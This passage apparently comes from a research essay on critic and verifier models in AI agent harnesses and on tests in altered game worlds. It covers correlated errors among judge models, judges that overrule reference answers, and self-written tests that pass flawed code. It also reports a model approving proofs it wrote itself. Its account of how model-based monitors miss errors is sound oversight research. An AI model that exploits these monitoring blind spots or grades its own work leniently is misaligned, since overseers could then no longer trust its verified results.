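An agent that fixes a bug in the wrong copy of a file gets no error message to make it reconsider. Many harnesses therefore add a critic or a verifier. A critic is a model call that reviews the agent's recent behaviour and advises it. A verifier judges whether a step or result is correct, and may be another model call or an ordinary program that runs a test.

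A critic often runs on the same model as the agent, so it was trained on the same walkthroughs and manuals. It also reads the agent's log, including any false claims in it. It differs mainly in its instructions, which are to look for mistakes rather than choose the next move. This catches some errors, but if the model recalls the wrong version of a game, the critic will probably share the agent's mistake.

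### Guidance Gemini and Critique Claude

The critic in the Gemini Pokémon runs was called Guidance Gemini. According to Gemini Plays Pokemon, it reviewed the agent's last 100 actions every 25 turns. If one turn is one action, each action appears in four successive reviews. But the same model does all four reviews and reads much of the same log each time, so if it misses a mistake in one review, it will probably miss it in the others.

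Each review by the critic, Guidance Gemini, included a "walkthrough" of what to do next. The developer considered supplying a real guide but didn't, "to keep things fair", so the walkthrough came from Gemini's training data and was often wrong or incomplete. If the agent recalls an item that exists only in a remake and the walkthrough mentions it too, the agent may take this as independent advice, although it adds no evidence because it comes from the same training data. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 says that Guidance Gemini contributed to the agent's fixations on false beliefs.

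The same harness had a pathfinder, another instance of Gemini that worked out routes through mazes by reasoning alone. It had the same memory as the agent, but its mistakes were much less dangerous because a wrong route soon led the character into a wall, whereas wrong advice to look for an item in the next town could go uncorrected for hours.

A critic can also pick up a false claim from the log. The author of *Research Notes* ran one each time the harness summarised the context, with instructions to give hints if the agent seemed stuck and a description of the usual signs. Every once in a while it believed a hallucination from the main conversation and repeated it. The author still found that it helped more than it hurt, mainly by getting the agent out of silly loops. (This is one person's impression from watching runs, not a measured comparison.)

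Claude's first trip through Mt. Moon took 69 hours, partly because it was looking for a way around the cave that didn't exist. According to a viewer, it got through after Critique Claude, the critic in these runs, recognised that it was stuck in a loop. A critic can detect a loop without any knowledge of Pokémon, because the repeated actions are in the log. Shared memory may even have helped here, since any walkthrough would have directed the player through the cave. But Claude later went round Mt. Moon more than 100 times on the same stream with a critic in place, so the critic didn't reliably stop loops.

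### What a shared recollection costs

Invented figures can illustrate the effect of shared memory. Suppose the agent makes an error on 20% of its steps, and the critic misses 20% of errors, whatever their cause. Errors then get past the critic on 4% of steps (0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose that half of the agent's errors come from a recollection that the critic shares, and that the critic misses all of these. They make up 10% of steps. The critic still misses 20% of the other errors, which adds 2% of steps, for a total of 12%. Three times as many errors get through as before, even though the agent makes the same number.

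Extra critics of the same kind hardly help:

| Number of critics | Steps with an undetected error, no shared recollection | Steps with an undetected error, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 0.16% | 10.08% |

The critic's approval is also weaker evidence that a step is correct than it seems. If the critic never objects to a correct step, it approves 84% of steps in the first case, and about one in 21 of those is wrong. In the second case it approves 92%, and about one in eight of those is wrong.

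A developer who tests the critic by planting random mistakes in a log, such as a wrong coordinate or a skipped step, could easily be misled. The critic would catch 80% of these mistakes, so the developer would expect errors in 4% of steps to slip through. Finding the real figure would require testing the critic on errors the agent made itself.

Shared knowledge can also help a critic catch errors. The models mistook the aide in Professor Oak's laboratory for Oak, even though their knowledge included Oak's actual location. A critic with the same knowledge could have caught the mistake by taking a fresh look at the log.

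### How often different models make the same mistake

A critic from another company may still share the agent's errors, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected by chance with three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

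Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after allowing for company, architecture and size. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Some of this agreement may not come from memory, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. Whatever the cause, a critic that finds the agent's wrong answer convincing is likely to miss the error.

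Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The basic measure, which they take from earlier work, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

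so if the two models agree in this sense on 91% of questions, κ is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine it by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probabilities that the models give to each option. They applied it to 130 models and found that those from different developers made more similar mistakes the more capable they were.

They then had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others, without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it. The correlation averaged 0.84, and was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for each model's actual accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and Llama got 51%.

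Kim and colleagues explain that a judge without an answer key accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, so it overrates models weaker than itself. It also underrates stronger models, because it marks down their correct answers when its own are wrong. An agent's critic could likewise mark it down for discovering something unusual about a modified game.

For frontier judges, switching to a different provider may not reduce shared errors at all. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models choose the better of two answers and measured the correlation between their errors (0 means unrelated, 1 identical). The correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. Between a frontier judge and an open-weight one, it was only 0.07. The pattern was weaker on a second dataset, about safety, where the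 correlation was nearly as high among open-weight judges (0.29) as among Gemini judges (0.32).

These correlations fit into the earlier arithmetic. If the agent is wrong with probability *p*, the critic with probability *q*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, then both are wrong with probability

*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

Suppose again that the agent and the critic each err on 20% of steps, and that every step is a choice between two options, so they agree whenever both are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.42, both are wrong on 10.7% of steps, and the critic misses 54% of the agent's errors, compared with 20% if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.07, it misses 26%.

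An open-weight critic is likely to be less accurate. If it errs on 30% of steps, it still misses only 36% of the agent's errors, fewer than the frontier critic does. But it also objects to a correct choice on 23% of steps, compared with 9% for the frontier critic. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a false objection costs. (The error rates are invented, and correlations measured on pairs of chatbot answers may not hold for steps in a game.)

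A large panel of judges doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth about *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. Here *r* was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth less than 2.6 votes.

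The panel of nine judges got 72.0% of 1,000 questions right, and its best member alone got 71.8%. All nine gave the same answer on 319 questions, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so some of these errors are debatable.

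### Judges that overrule the answer key

A critic that is given the right answer depends less on its memory, provided it uses that answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this in *Judging Against the Reference*. They gave thirteen models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer of the same type. Half of the candidates matched the new reference and half matched the original.

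On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference answers were replaced with new ones. It probably rejected most of the original and new answers alike, because a judge that rejected everything would score 50%, and the judges' accuracy fell most on candidates that matched the new reference. If GPT-4o had ignored the reference, it would have accepted the original answers, rejected the new ones, and scored close to zero. Llama 3.3 70B scored 36.2%, which is possible only if it accepted more than a quarter of the answers that contradicted the reference.

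When the replacement matched what the judge already believed, accuracy hardly changed. The judges therefore understood the task, and their difficulty came from the conflict between the replacement and their memory. They also did worse when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one.

Many of the replacements were absurd. For one question about goalkeepers, the reference named someone who had never been a footballer. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o scored 77.1%. This agrees with *ClashEval*, where GPT-4o accepted a slightly wrong drug dose but not a ridiculous one. A correct rule for a modified game can look just as absurd. A judge given the rule that mining stone yields diamonds may well mark the agent down for following it.

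Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation because detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning in the prompt all failed to resolve it. But their results suggest that newer models have largely overcome it. GPT-5's score on the science questions fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% with the replaced references. Training a model to reason also seems to help, since Qwen3-30B scored 49.3% with the replaced references and its reasoning version scored 85.2%. *Task Matters* found that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge in a small test with 50 examples, and warns that the bias could get worse in stronger models. But that warning is based on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicts in other tasks, whereas Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a judge.

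A current critic that receives the right rule will probably apply it, but in most agent runs nobody can supply the rule. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment with a verifier that had no reference answer. The share of wrong answers it recognised fell from 68% to 17% as the model that wrote them got stronger. Shared errors could explain part of this drop, although a stronger model's mistakes are also likely to be harder to find.

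### Checks run in the environment

The result of a test run in the environment doesn't depend on what any model remembers. If a library has dropped a function, a program that calls it will fail, even if the agent and all its critics remember the function. In the calculation with invented figures, a test that misses 20% of errors, whatever their origin, would bring the share of steps with an undetected error back down from 12% to 4%.

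The survey includes a comparison, on a single set of maths problems, of a program that checks final answers against a key and a language model acting as verifier. The program accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones, which is often a risk when an answer can be written in several ways. The model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and 83.8% of correct ones, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. If 80% of all answers are correct, only about 91% of those the model approves are correct.

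Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, built a verifier from the rules and current state of a game. Two agents sit at a table and have to put objects into the right bins. Each knows only some of the constraints, such as that the bear and the ball belong in the same row, and can reach only part of the table. At each turn, an agent proposes four actions. The verifier then checks them in several ways:

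1. It checks whether the action is physically possible, for example whether the object is where the agent thinks it is.
2. It looks for redundant messages, such as telling the partner something they already know.
3. It combines the known constraints into new ones. If A is in the same row as B, and B in the same row as C, then A and C share a row.
4. It rejects actions that conflict with any of this, and the agent takes the first one that passes.

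The verifier raised the share of games won by 10 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model and on what the agents could tell each other. For example, when the agents could both offer and request information, Llama 3.1 8B with step-by-step reasoning increased its win rate from 59% to 89%. On games with more objects than any in its training, its win rate rose from 31% to 76%. The share of steps on which it misunderstood a rule fell from 28% to 14%.

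Peng and colleagues didn't compare their verifier with a critic that runs on a language model, and some of the gain may come from having four tries per turn. They also knew the game's rules when they wrote the verifier. Someone who wrote one for a modified game from the standard rulebook would build the agent's mistakes about the rules into it.

Critics can also read the results of a test. *DIANOIA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several model calls propose solutions, the system runs or otherwise checks them, and reviewers use the results to suggest repairs. The reviewers were wrong 5.8% of the time on short programming tasks, where they saw what happened when the code ran, and 17.5% of the time on maths problems, where another model call did the checking. This is consistent with execution helping, but the tasks are different, so it's hard to say how much of the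 gap is due to the check.

In a simpler test in the same paper, Yang and colleagues had a model write three solutions and kept the one that did best on the check. With a recent Qwen model, this raised accuracy on the programming tasks from 78.4% to 83.2% but lowered it on the maths problems from 84.2% to 83.8%. With an older Qwen model, it raised accuracy on both, by slightly more on the maths.

Reviewers may make the same errors even when they can see test results. If three reviewers each err 5.8% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong in only about one case in 5,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, Yang and colleagues' formula gives about 2.9%, or one case in 34. They did not measure the correlation between reviewers, only one of −0.15 between the solutions that different model calls proposed. In practice, going from one reviewer to three raised accuracy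 only from 84.6% to 85.8% and used about 2.6 times as many tokens.

Shared memory could be part of the reason. A test result shows that the program failed, but a reviewer still has to work out why and suggest a repair. To do that, it may rely on the same outdated knowledge as the agent.

### When the test is missing or wrong

Tests can pass programs that don't work. The survey reports that the original tests for the programming tasks in *DIANOIA* accepted 15.3% of one model's solutions that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these solutions were wrong, so the larger set also had errors.

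An agent that writes its own tests relies on the same memory it used to write the program. If it misremembers what a function should return, it can write the wrong value into both the program and the test, and the test will pass. Models also write tests that reject correct code. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of model-written tests for software repairs were defective and rejected the known correct repair.

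A test can also contain outdated information about the environment. Programmers often replace an outside service with a stand-in that returns a fixed reply, so they can run tests offline. Suppose a weather service used to report temperatures in Fahrenheit and has switched to Celsius, but the stand-in still returns the old reply. An agent that remembers the Fahrenheit version writes its program accordingly, and the test passes. In real use, the program reads 30 degrees Celsius as 30 degrees Fahrenheit and warns of frost on a hot day. An agent that had looked up the current format would fail the same test, and might then change its correct program to match the old format.

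Often there is no test. In a game, an agent can offer the guard a lemonade to find out whether he takes it, but no single action can show that an item doesn't exist anywhere. Open problems in mathematics have no answer key. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) had agents work on the open problem of how much of a two-way conversation an adversary can erase before the message is lost. When an agent claimed a proof, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had to review and approve it.

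Twelve attempts reached the panel, and none passed. In ten of them, Claude's review was an error or a reply that the system couldn't read, and the system recorded it as a rejection. Those ten would have failed even with a perfect proof, so the lack of passes doesn't show that the panel was strict. The stored reviews mentioned the technical failure but had the same verdict as a real objection, and the system didn't alert anyone to the difference.

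Gemini approved three attempts that GPT rejected, all claiming to solve the problem. Of the twelve attempts, ten came from a run in which Gemini also wrote the proofs and two from a run in which Claude wrote them, so Gemini wrote at least one of the three proofs it approved. If Gemini had been the only judge, the system would have announced a solution three times.

This supports using different models as judges, even if their errors are correlated. But no expert examined the three proofs, so GPT's objections haven't been confirmed. Xu and colleagues also note that they can't tell how much of the benefit came from using a different model, and how much from a second try or from not letting a model grade its own work.

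### Objections stored as facts

The critics in *VIVA LA VIDA* caused another problem when they worked as intended. The system kept a library of lemmas, small results that later agents could look up, extracted from the critics' reviews as well as from the proofs. All the reviews were of rejected attempts, and they supplied 24 of the 93 lemmas that the three runs added.

One lemma is that a certain equation gives *p* = 3/7. The arithmetic is correct, but a result in a critique may depend on an assumption that the critic made only to show that it leads nowhere. The extraction step kept the result and dropped the argument around it. Another lemma was a reviewer's correction of a sum, which a later agent could mistake for an established fact about the problem. A game critic's advice could lose its context in the same way, so that "Even if the cave were to the north, the bridge is out" might end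 up in the notes as "the cave is to the north".

The extraction step was quite good at keeping bad proofs out. Xu and colleagues found that it took an average of 0.25 lemmas from each of eight attempts that the agent had invented on instruction during a trial, compared with 3.82 from a genuine attempt. The step had no similar protection against a reviewer's sentences taken out of context.

Of the 1,469 answers the library gave agents, 174 cited at least one lemma from a review, and 168 of those went to the run with GPT-5.4 as the author. None of that run's own attempts had reached the reviewers, so the lemmas must have come from reviews of other agents' proofs. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether the lemmas made the run's work worse.

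## Testing agents in altered and invented environments

When an agent fails in a modified game, its memory may have misled it, or the modification may have made the game harder. It is often impossible to tell which from a log. Experimenters have therefore built altered environments by deliberately changing the rules, layout or names of known ones, and compared how agents perform in the original and altered versions.

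Experimenters can alter a game such as tic-tac-toe in two ways. They can keep the board but declare that three in a row loses. An agent that follows the usual strategy will then play badly, so this version tests whether memory misleads the agent. They can also keep the rules but present the game as one of picking numbers that add up to 15. The usual strategy still works if the agent sees that it applies, so a lower score suggests that the agent depended on the familiar board. Experimenters can also invent a game that nobody has written about and measure how fast an agent learns it when it has no strategy to remember.

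### Chess with the knights and bishops swapped

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues set out the altered-rules design for language models by changing one usual assumption in each of eleven tasks. For example, models had to add in base 9 instead of base 10, or run programs in a version of Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0. The same question can then have a different right answer, as with 27 + 15, which is 42 in base 10 and 43 in base 9.

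In the chess task, the models judged whether a four-move opening was legal. The altered version swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops, so White's knights start on c1 and f1. Moving a knight to f3, one of the most common early moves in chess, is then illegal, while moving one to e3 becomes legal. A model that relies on ordinary openings will misjudge both moves.

A model could also fail because it misinterpreted the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added a much easier question to each task. They asked where the knights and bishops start in chess, and which number follows a given one in arithmetic. A model that passes this check and fails the main task has interpreted the rule correctly but can't apply it. GPT-4 usually passed, but it and the three other models (GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2) consistently did worse on the altered tasks. They still did better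 than chance on most of these tasks, so they weren't only repeating memorized answers.

Wu and colleagues tried to make the altered tasks as hard as the originals, but they concede that this isn't always possible, since base 11, for instance, has an extra digit. Comparing the altered versions with each other gives better evidence that familiarity matters. The models added more accurately in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Difficulty is a poor explanation, because base 16 has six more digits than base 10. A better explanation is familiarity, since programmers often use bases 8 and 16. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 also placed chords most accurately in one that guitarists commonly use.

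Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap but didn't close it. These tests are single questions with the new rule in the prompt, whereas an agent in a modified game usually has to discover the rule itself.

### How Mars rewrites Crafter

Tang and colleagues built *Mars* to test that kind of discovery. In standard Crafter, the agent sees a small part of a 64 × 64 map and tries to unlock 22 achievements, from collecting wood to making an iron sword, while staying alive. *Mars* can change three groups of rules:

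- **Terrain:** what lies next to what, which ground the agent can walk on, and whether walking there heals, hurts or kills it.
- **Survival:** which creatures attack or shoot, which ones are edible, and what eating and drinking do.
- **Task dependencies:** what each material yields, which tool it requires, and what the agent needs to build a table or a furnace.

One of the test worlds changes only the task dependencies:

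| | Standard Crafter | Altered world |
|---|---|---|
| Source of wood | Trees, by hand | Grass, by hand |
| Yield from trees | Wood, by hand | Stone, with an iron pickaxe |
| Yield from stone | Stone, with a wooden pickaxe | Diamond, by hand |
| Yield from coal | Coal, with a wooden pickaxe | Iron, with a wooden pickaxe |
| Yield from diamond | Diamond, with an iron pickaxe | Coal, by hand |
| Materials for a table | Two wood | Two diamonds |
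| Materials for a furnace | Four stone | Four iron |

An agent that knows Crafter will start by walking to a tree. In this altered version, the tree gives it nothing until it has an iron pickaxe, and the agent may already be standing on grass that would give it wood.

Random changes could easily produce a world that nobody can finish. If mining wood required a wooden pickaxe, and making the pickaxe required wood, the agent could never begin. Tang and colleagues guard against this in several ways:

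1. Every item has at least one source, and every tool has a use.
2. Gains and losses balance. If cows hurt the agent, something else, such as eating a zombie, must restore its health.
3. A program lists what each achievement requires, including alternative ways to get it, and searches for a complete path to every achievement.
4. Another check confirms that the agent can reach the materials. For example, diamonds that it can't yet mine must not wall off the stone it needs first.
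5. A simulation unlocks all the achievements in order to confirm that the world contains enough of everything. It has to keep count as it goes, because mining one block may leave a different material behind.

Tang and colleagues also invited skilled Crafter players to try the seven test worlds. After five episodes of practice, the players earned rewards of 16 to 18, with one point per achievement. They also had expectations from the standard game, so people can overcome such expectations fairly quickly.

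The main measure is an overall score. If *sᵢ* is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement *i*, and there are *N* achievements, the score is

S = exp((1/N) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1

The logarithm gives a lot of weight to gains on achievements that the agent rarely unlocks. Raising one achievement from 0% to 1% counts about as much as raising another from 50% to 100%, because 1 + *sᵢ* roughly doubles in both cases. An agent that always unlocks half the achievements and never unlocks the rest scores only about 9%, while one that unlocks every achievement half the time scores 50%.

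### Scores in the altered worlds

Tang and colleagues' simplest GPT-4 agent uses ReAct, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. They compared it with DreamerV3, a program that learns from images by trial and error and starts with no knowledge of games. They trained a separate copy of DreamerV3 in each world for a million steps. They also tested the copy trained in standard Crafter in the altered worlds, without further training.

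| Rules that differ from Crafter | ReAct on GPT-4 | DreamerV3, trained in this world | DreamerV3, trained in Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| Terrain | 7.6% | 13.0% | 6.8% |
| Survival | 8.0% | 10.8% | 8.7% |
| Tasks | 4.6% | 12.1% | 3.4% |
| Terrain and survival | 7.1% | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Terrain and tasks | 3.8% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Survival and tasks | 1.3% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
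| All three | 1.0% | 4.0% | 1.1% |

The ReAct agent's score barely fell when only the terrain or only the survival rules changed, but it dropped to 1.3% when the survival and task rules both changed, and to 1.0% when the terrain changed too. This happened even though its prompt included a warning that some of Crafter's mechanics differed from those of Minecraft, the game it imitates.

### Misleading memory or a harder world

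DreamerV3 was trained separately in each world, so its results give some idea of how hard the worlds are for a learner without false expectations. With altered survival and task rules, it scored slightly higher than in standard Crafter, so that world isn't obviously harder. But its average reward fell from 11.5 to 9.6. Trees in the altered world drop a diamond half the time, even by hand, while a diamond in standard Crafter requires an iron pickaxe. This could help explain the higher score, because the scoring formula gives so much weight to rare achievements.

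But a world that an agent can learn to manage with a million steps of practice can still be very hard for a newcomer. In this one, the agent can drink only if it has a sapling, which it gets from sand. DreamerV3 can die of thirst many times before it learns this. One of Tang and colleagues' GPT-4 agents, with its drink level down to 1 out of 9, tried the water again and noted only that nothing had changed. An agent with no knowledge of Minecraft might have failed in the same way, so this failure isn't clear evidence that prior knowledge misled the agent.

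When all three groups of rules changed, DreamerV3's score also fell sharply, to 28% of its standard level, compared with about 12% for ReAct. Some of ReAct's drop is therefore probably due to the altered world being harder. For example, stepping into water is fatal there, whereas in standard Crafter the agent can't enter water. With altered terrain and tasks, ReAct kept 48% of its score and DreamerV3 kept 30%, so that comparison shows no sign of an extra penalty for misleading memory.

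The last column of the table comes closer to isolating the effect of a false prior, because it compares the same program in the same world after different training. With altered survival and task rules, DreamerV3 scored 2.3% after training in Crafter and 15.9% after training in the altered world. With all three groups altered, it scored 1.1% and 4.0%. But the Crafter-trained copy also had no training in the altered world, which could explain its lower scores. A fairer test would give it and an untrained copy the same amount of practice in the altered world. If the Crafter-trained copy then learned more slowly, what it learned in Crafter would be the likely cause.

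Tang and colleagues also gave the ReAct agent each world's actual rules as text. In the world with altered survival and task rules, its score rose from 1.3% to 9.2%, compared with 11.6% in standard Crafter with the rules supplied. Most of the drop in score therefore came from not knowing the rules. This doesn't show that false memories caused the drop, because an agent with no expectations wouldn't have known the rules either. The model remembers many of standard Crafter's rules, but in the altered world it loses that help and may also act on rules that no longer hold.

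The remaining gap between 9.2% and 11.6% is also ambiguous. The world could be harder even for an agent that knows its rules, or the agent could read a rule and still follow its memory. Judging by the logs, the second does happen. One agent worked out that a table requires two diamonds, but then planned to gather wood and place the table. Another kept looking for a tree although it could have mined nearby stone by hand.

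Giving an agent false rules allows a cleaner comparison, since the world and the model stay the same. The standard Crafter rules lowered the ReAct agent's reward from 5.0 to 1.8 in the world where only task dependencies had changed. In the other six altered worlds, the reward changed by no more than 0.7 in either direction. It rose slightly where terrain or survival rules had changed, perhaps because the crafting advice was still correct. In the two hardest worlds, the reward was already so low that false rules could hardly reduce it further.

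This experiment measures the harm from false text in the context. The harm from memory alone could be smaller or larger, because the model had already learned much of what the text contained, and the experiment couldn't remove that knowledge.

### What nine trials can and can't show

Tang and colleagues ran each GPT-4 agent nine times per world, which is enough to detect the largest effect. ReAct's average reward fell from 7.7 (standard deviation 1.6) in standard Crafter to 1.5 (standard deviation 1.3) with altered survival and task rules. The standard error of the difference is √(1.6²/9 + 1.3²/9), or about 0.69, so the drop of 6.2 is about nine standard errors.

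Changing the terrain as well lowered the reward from 1.5 to 0.7, but this drop is only about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance. The scores are also coarse, because an achievement's success rate over nine trials moves in steps of 11 percentage points. If the agent had unlocked an achievement it never otherwise reached in just one trial, its score of 1.3% would have risen to 1.6%, and its score of 8.0% to 9.1%.

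Each row of the table tests only one set of altered rules. More trials in the same world would give a better estimate for that world, but they wouldn't show whether another random set of survival and task changes would reduce performance as much. Likewise, DreamerV3's 20 trials are test episodes after training, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs. To measure the general effect of altered task rules, researchers would have to sample many worlds, even if they ran only a few trials in each.

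### Tic-tac-toe in disguise

Disguising a game should, in principle, leave its difficulty unchanged, because the rules stay the same. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had nine models play tic-tac-toe in its usual form and in four disguises.

The mildest disguise of tic-tac-toe leaves out the name and replaces X and O with B and W. In the second, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game because the numbers fit into a square with the rows 2 7 6, 9 5 1 and 4 3 8, where the only sets of three that add up to 15 are the rows, columns and diagonals. The third version adds 5 to each number and raises the target to 30. The last turns the numbers into jumps across a river 15 units wide, which a player must cross in exactly three jumps.

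Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. Rada and Lisý then calculated how often the model chose a best possible move, ignoring positions where every move was equally good. They also counted how many summaries of the model's reasoning named tic-tac-toe. Averaged over the nine models, the results are:

| Version | Best possible moves | Reasoning that names tic-tac-toe | Output tokens per move |
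|---|---|---|---|
| Usual form | 95% | – | 3,200 |
| Name and symbols changed | 95% | 78% | 3,400 |
| Three numbers that make 15 | 97% | 86% | 4,800 |
| Three numbers that make 30 | 94% | 49% | 6,800 |
| River crossing | 89% | 66% | 8,100 |

The disguises hardly changed how well most models played, but the models wrote about two and a half times as much per move in the river game as in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Some models' scores did drop sharply. In the river game, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fell from 96% to 70% and Qwen 3.5 from 95% to 72%. GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS, the weakest players of the ordinary game, each lost 10 to 12 points when the target was 30.

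Recognising the game didn't seem necessary for playing it well. When the target was 30, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of its reasoning but made 99% of its moves correctly. Rada and Lisý take this as a sign that models work out their moves during play. They also point out that a model may recognise a game without naming it, and may then use a remembered strategy. Their disguises therefore don't cleanly separate reasoning from recall.

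The results for Nim were similar. In the version tested, players take stones from piles, and whoever takes the last stone loses. The experiment started with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, a position from which the first player loses against perfect play. Rada and Lisý disguised the piles as light bulbs to dim or characters to move to safety, and in another version they had players add stones until the piles reached a target. The adding version caused the largest drops, but even there every model chose a best move at least 91% of the time.

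Disguising a code repository reduced performance more. When Chen and colleagues renamed everything in familiar projects, the share of issues that models solved fell by 6 to 14 percentage points. The difference is probably due to what the models had remembered. Someone who forgets the strategy for tic-tac-toe can work it out again from the rules, but nobody can deduce which file contains a bug in Django from the rules of Python.

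A simple game can also give a misleading impression of how well a model plays without relying on memory. Three of the strongest models played tic-tac-toe almost perfectly in every disguise, but each lost all ten of its games of ordinary Connect Four against a search program with a limited budget. Connect Four is well known and has simple rules, so a model may do poorly in an unfamiliar game for reasons other than its unfamiliarity.

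A new story can also change how an agent behaves, even when it isn't disguising a famous game. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) uses three text-based investigation games, one of them set in a corporate IT department. All three have the same structure, including four stages, six locations and four types of action. If an agent behaves differently in the IT game than in the other two, the story is the likely cause, since the decisions are the same. The games still differ in small ways, such as having five characters in one and seven in another, but these differences weaken the design only if they affect play.

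### Twenty invented games

*Learn2Play Bench* uses twenty new text games instead of known ones. Li and colleagues wrote them with hidden rules, some of them deliberately counterintuitive. In one, the player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and working hard doesn't help. In another, the player chooses dishes for a king and has to infer his tastes from what he accepts or refuses. The agent receives a goal and a list of possible actions, and discovers the rest by playing.

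The agent plays each game for five episodes, or ten for the five hardest games, and can use what it learned in earlier episodes. Ten of the games stay the same between episodes. In the other ten, the characters, objects or layout change but the rules don't, so an agent can't succeed by repeating the same list of actions. Li and colleagues ran three trials per game and gave the five hardest games half the weight in the total.

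Scores are on a common scale. The peak is the score of the best episode in a trial, and the average covers all episodes. The learning gain compares the last two episodes with the first two in a five-episode game, and the last three with the first three in a ten-episode game.

| Player | Peak | Average | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
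| Best three humans | 79.1 | 50.1 | +18.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Best five humans | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

The best single human result was higher than any agent's, but Claude Opus 5.5's peak was higher than the average of the best three, and its average over all episodes was higher than that of any human group. These results only partly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that top human players outperform the best agent. They also chose the human groups by peak score, which favours people who had one lucky episode. The models' results also depend on the harness. All the models in the table ran in OpenCode, a program for coding agents. With other methods of keeping experience, Claude Opus 5's peak fell to between 50.7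 and 66.1.

The improvement seems to come from experience. When Li and colleagues made agents start each episode without anything they had learned in earlier ones, the learning gain was +0.3 for Kimi K3 and −5.1 for Claude Opus 5. In the logs, Opus 5 and Qwen 3.8 Max tested their ideas about the hidden rules and revised them when the results didn't fit. Weaker models sometimes kept repeating an action after it had stopped working. GPT-5 Mini, for example, kept choosing the king's dishes by their position on the menu.

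None of this measures how much a false prior lowers an agent's score. An agent may score low in the first episode of the promotion game because it starts by working hard, which is supposed to lead to promotion. But it may also score low because the game is complicated or because it is trying things at random. To tell these explanations apart, Li and colleagues would need a second version of the game in which hard work does lead to promotion and everything else is the same.

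The learning gain can make an agent with a false prior look like the better learner. An agent that scores 20 at first because it expects the wrong rule, and later reaches 70, has a gain of 50. An agent without that expectation might start at 50 and also reach 70, for a gain of only 20.

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar visual environments, doesn't pair them with conventional versions either. People can solve all of its environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that the best model scored 0.50% when it was released in March 2026. In September, the foundation measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on its standard harness and 99.9% on one with context-management features designed by OpenAI. This large gain shows that a current agent can work out an unfamiliar environment from scratch, but not whether the same agent would notice that a familiar one has changed. Because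 the same model scored so differently on the two harnesses, the score can't be treated as a measure of the model alone.

### One game under three sets of names

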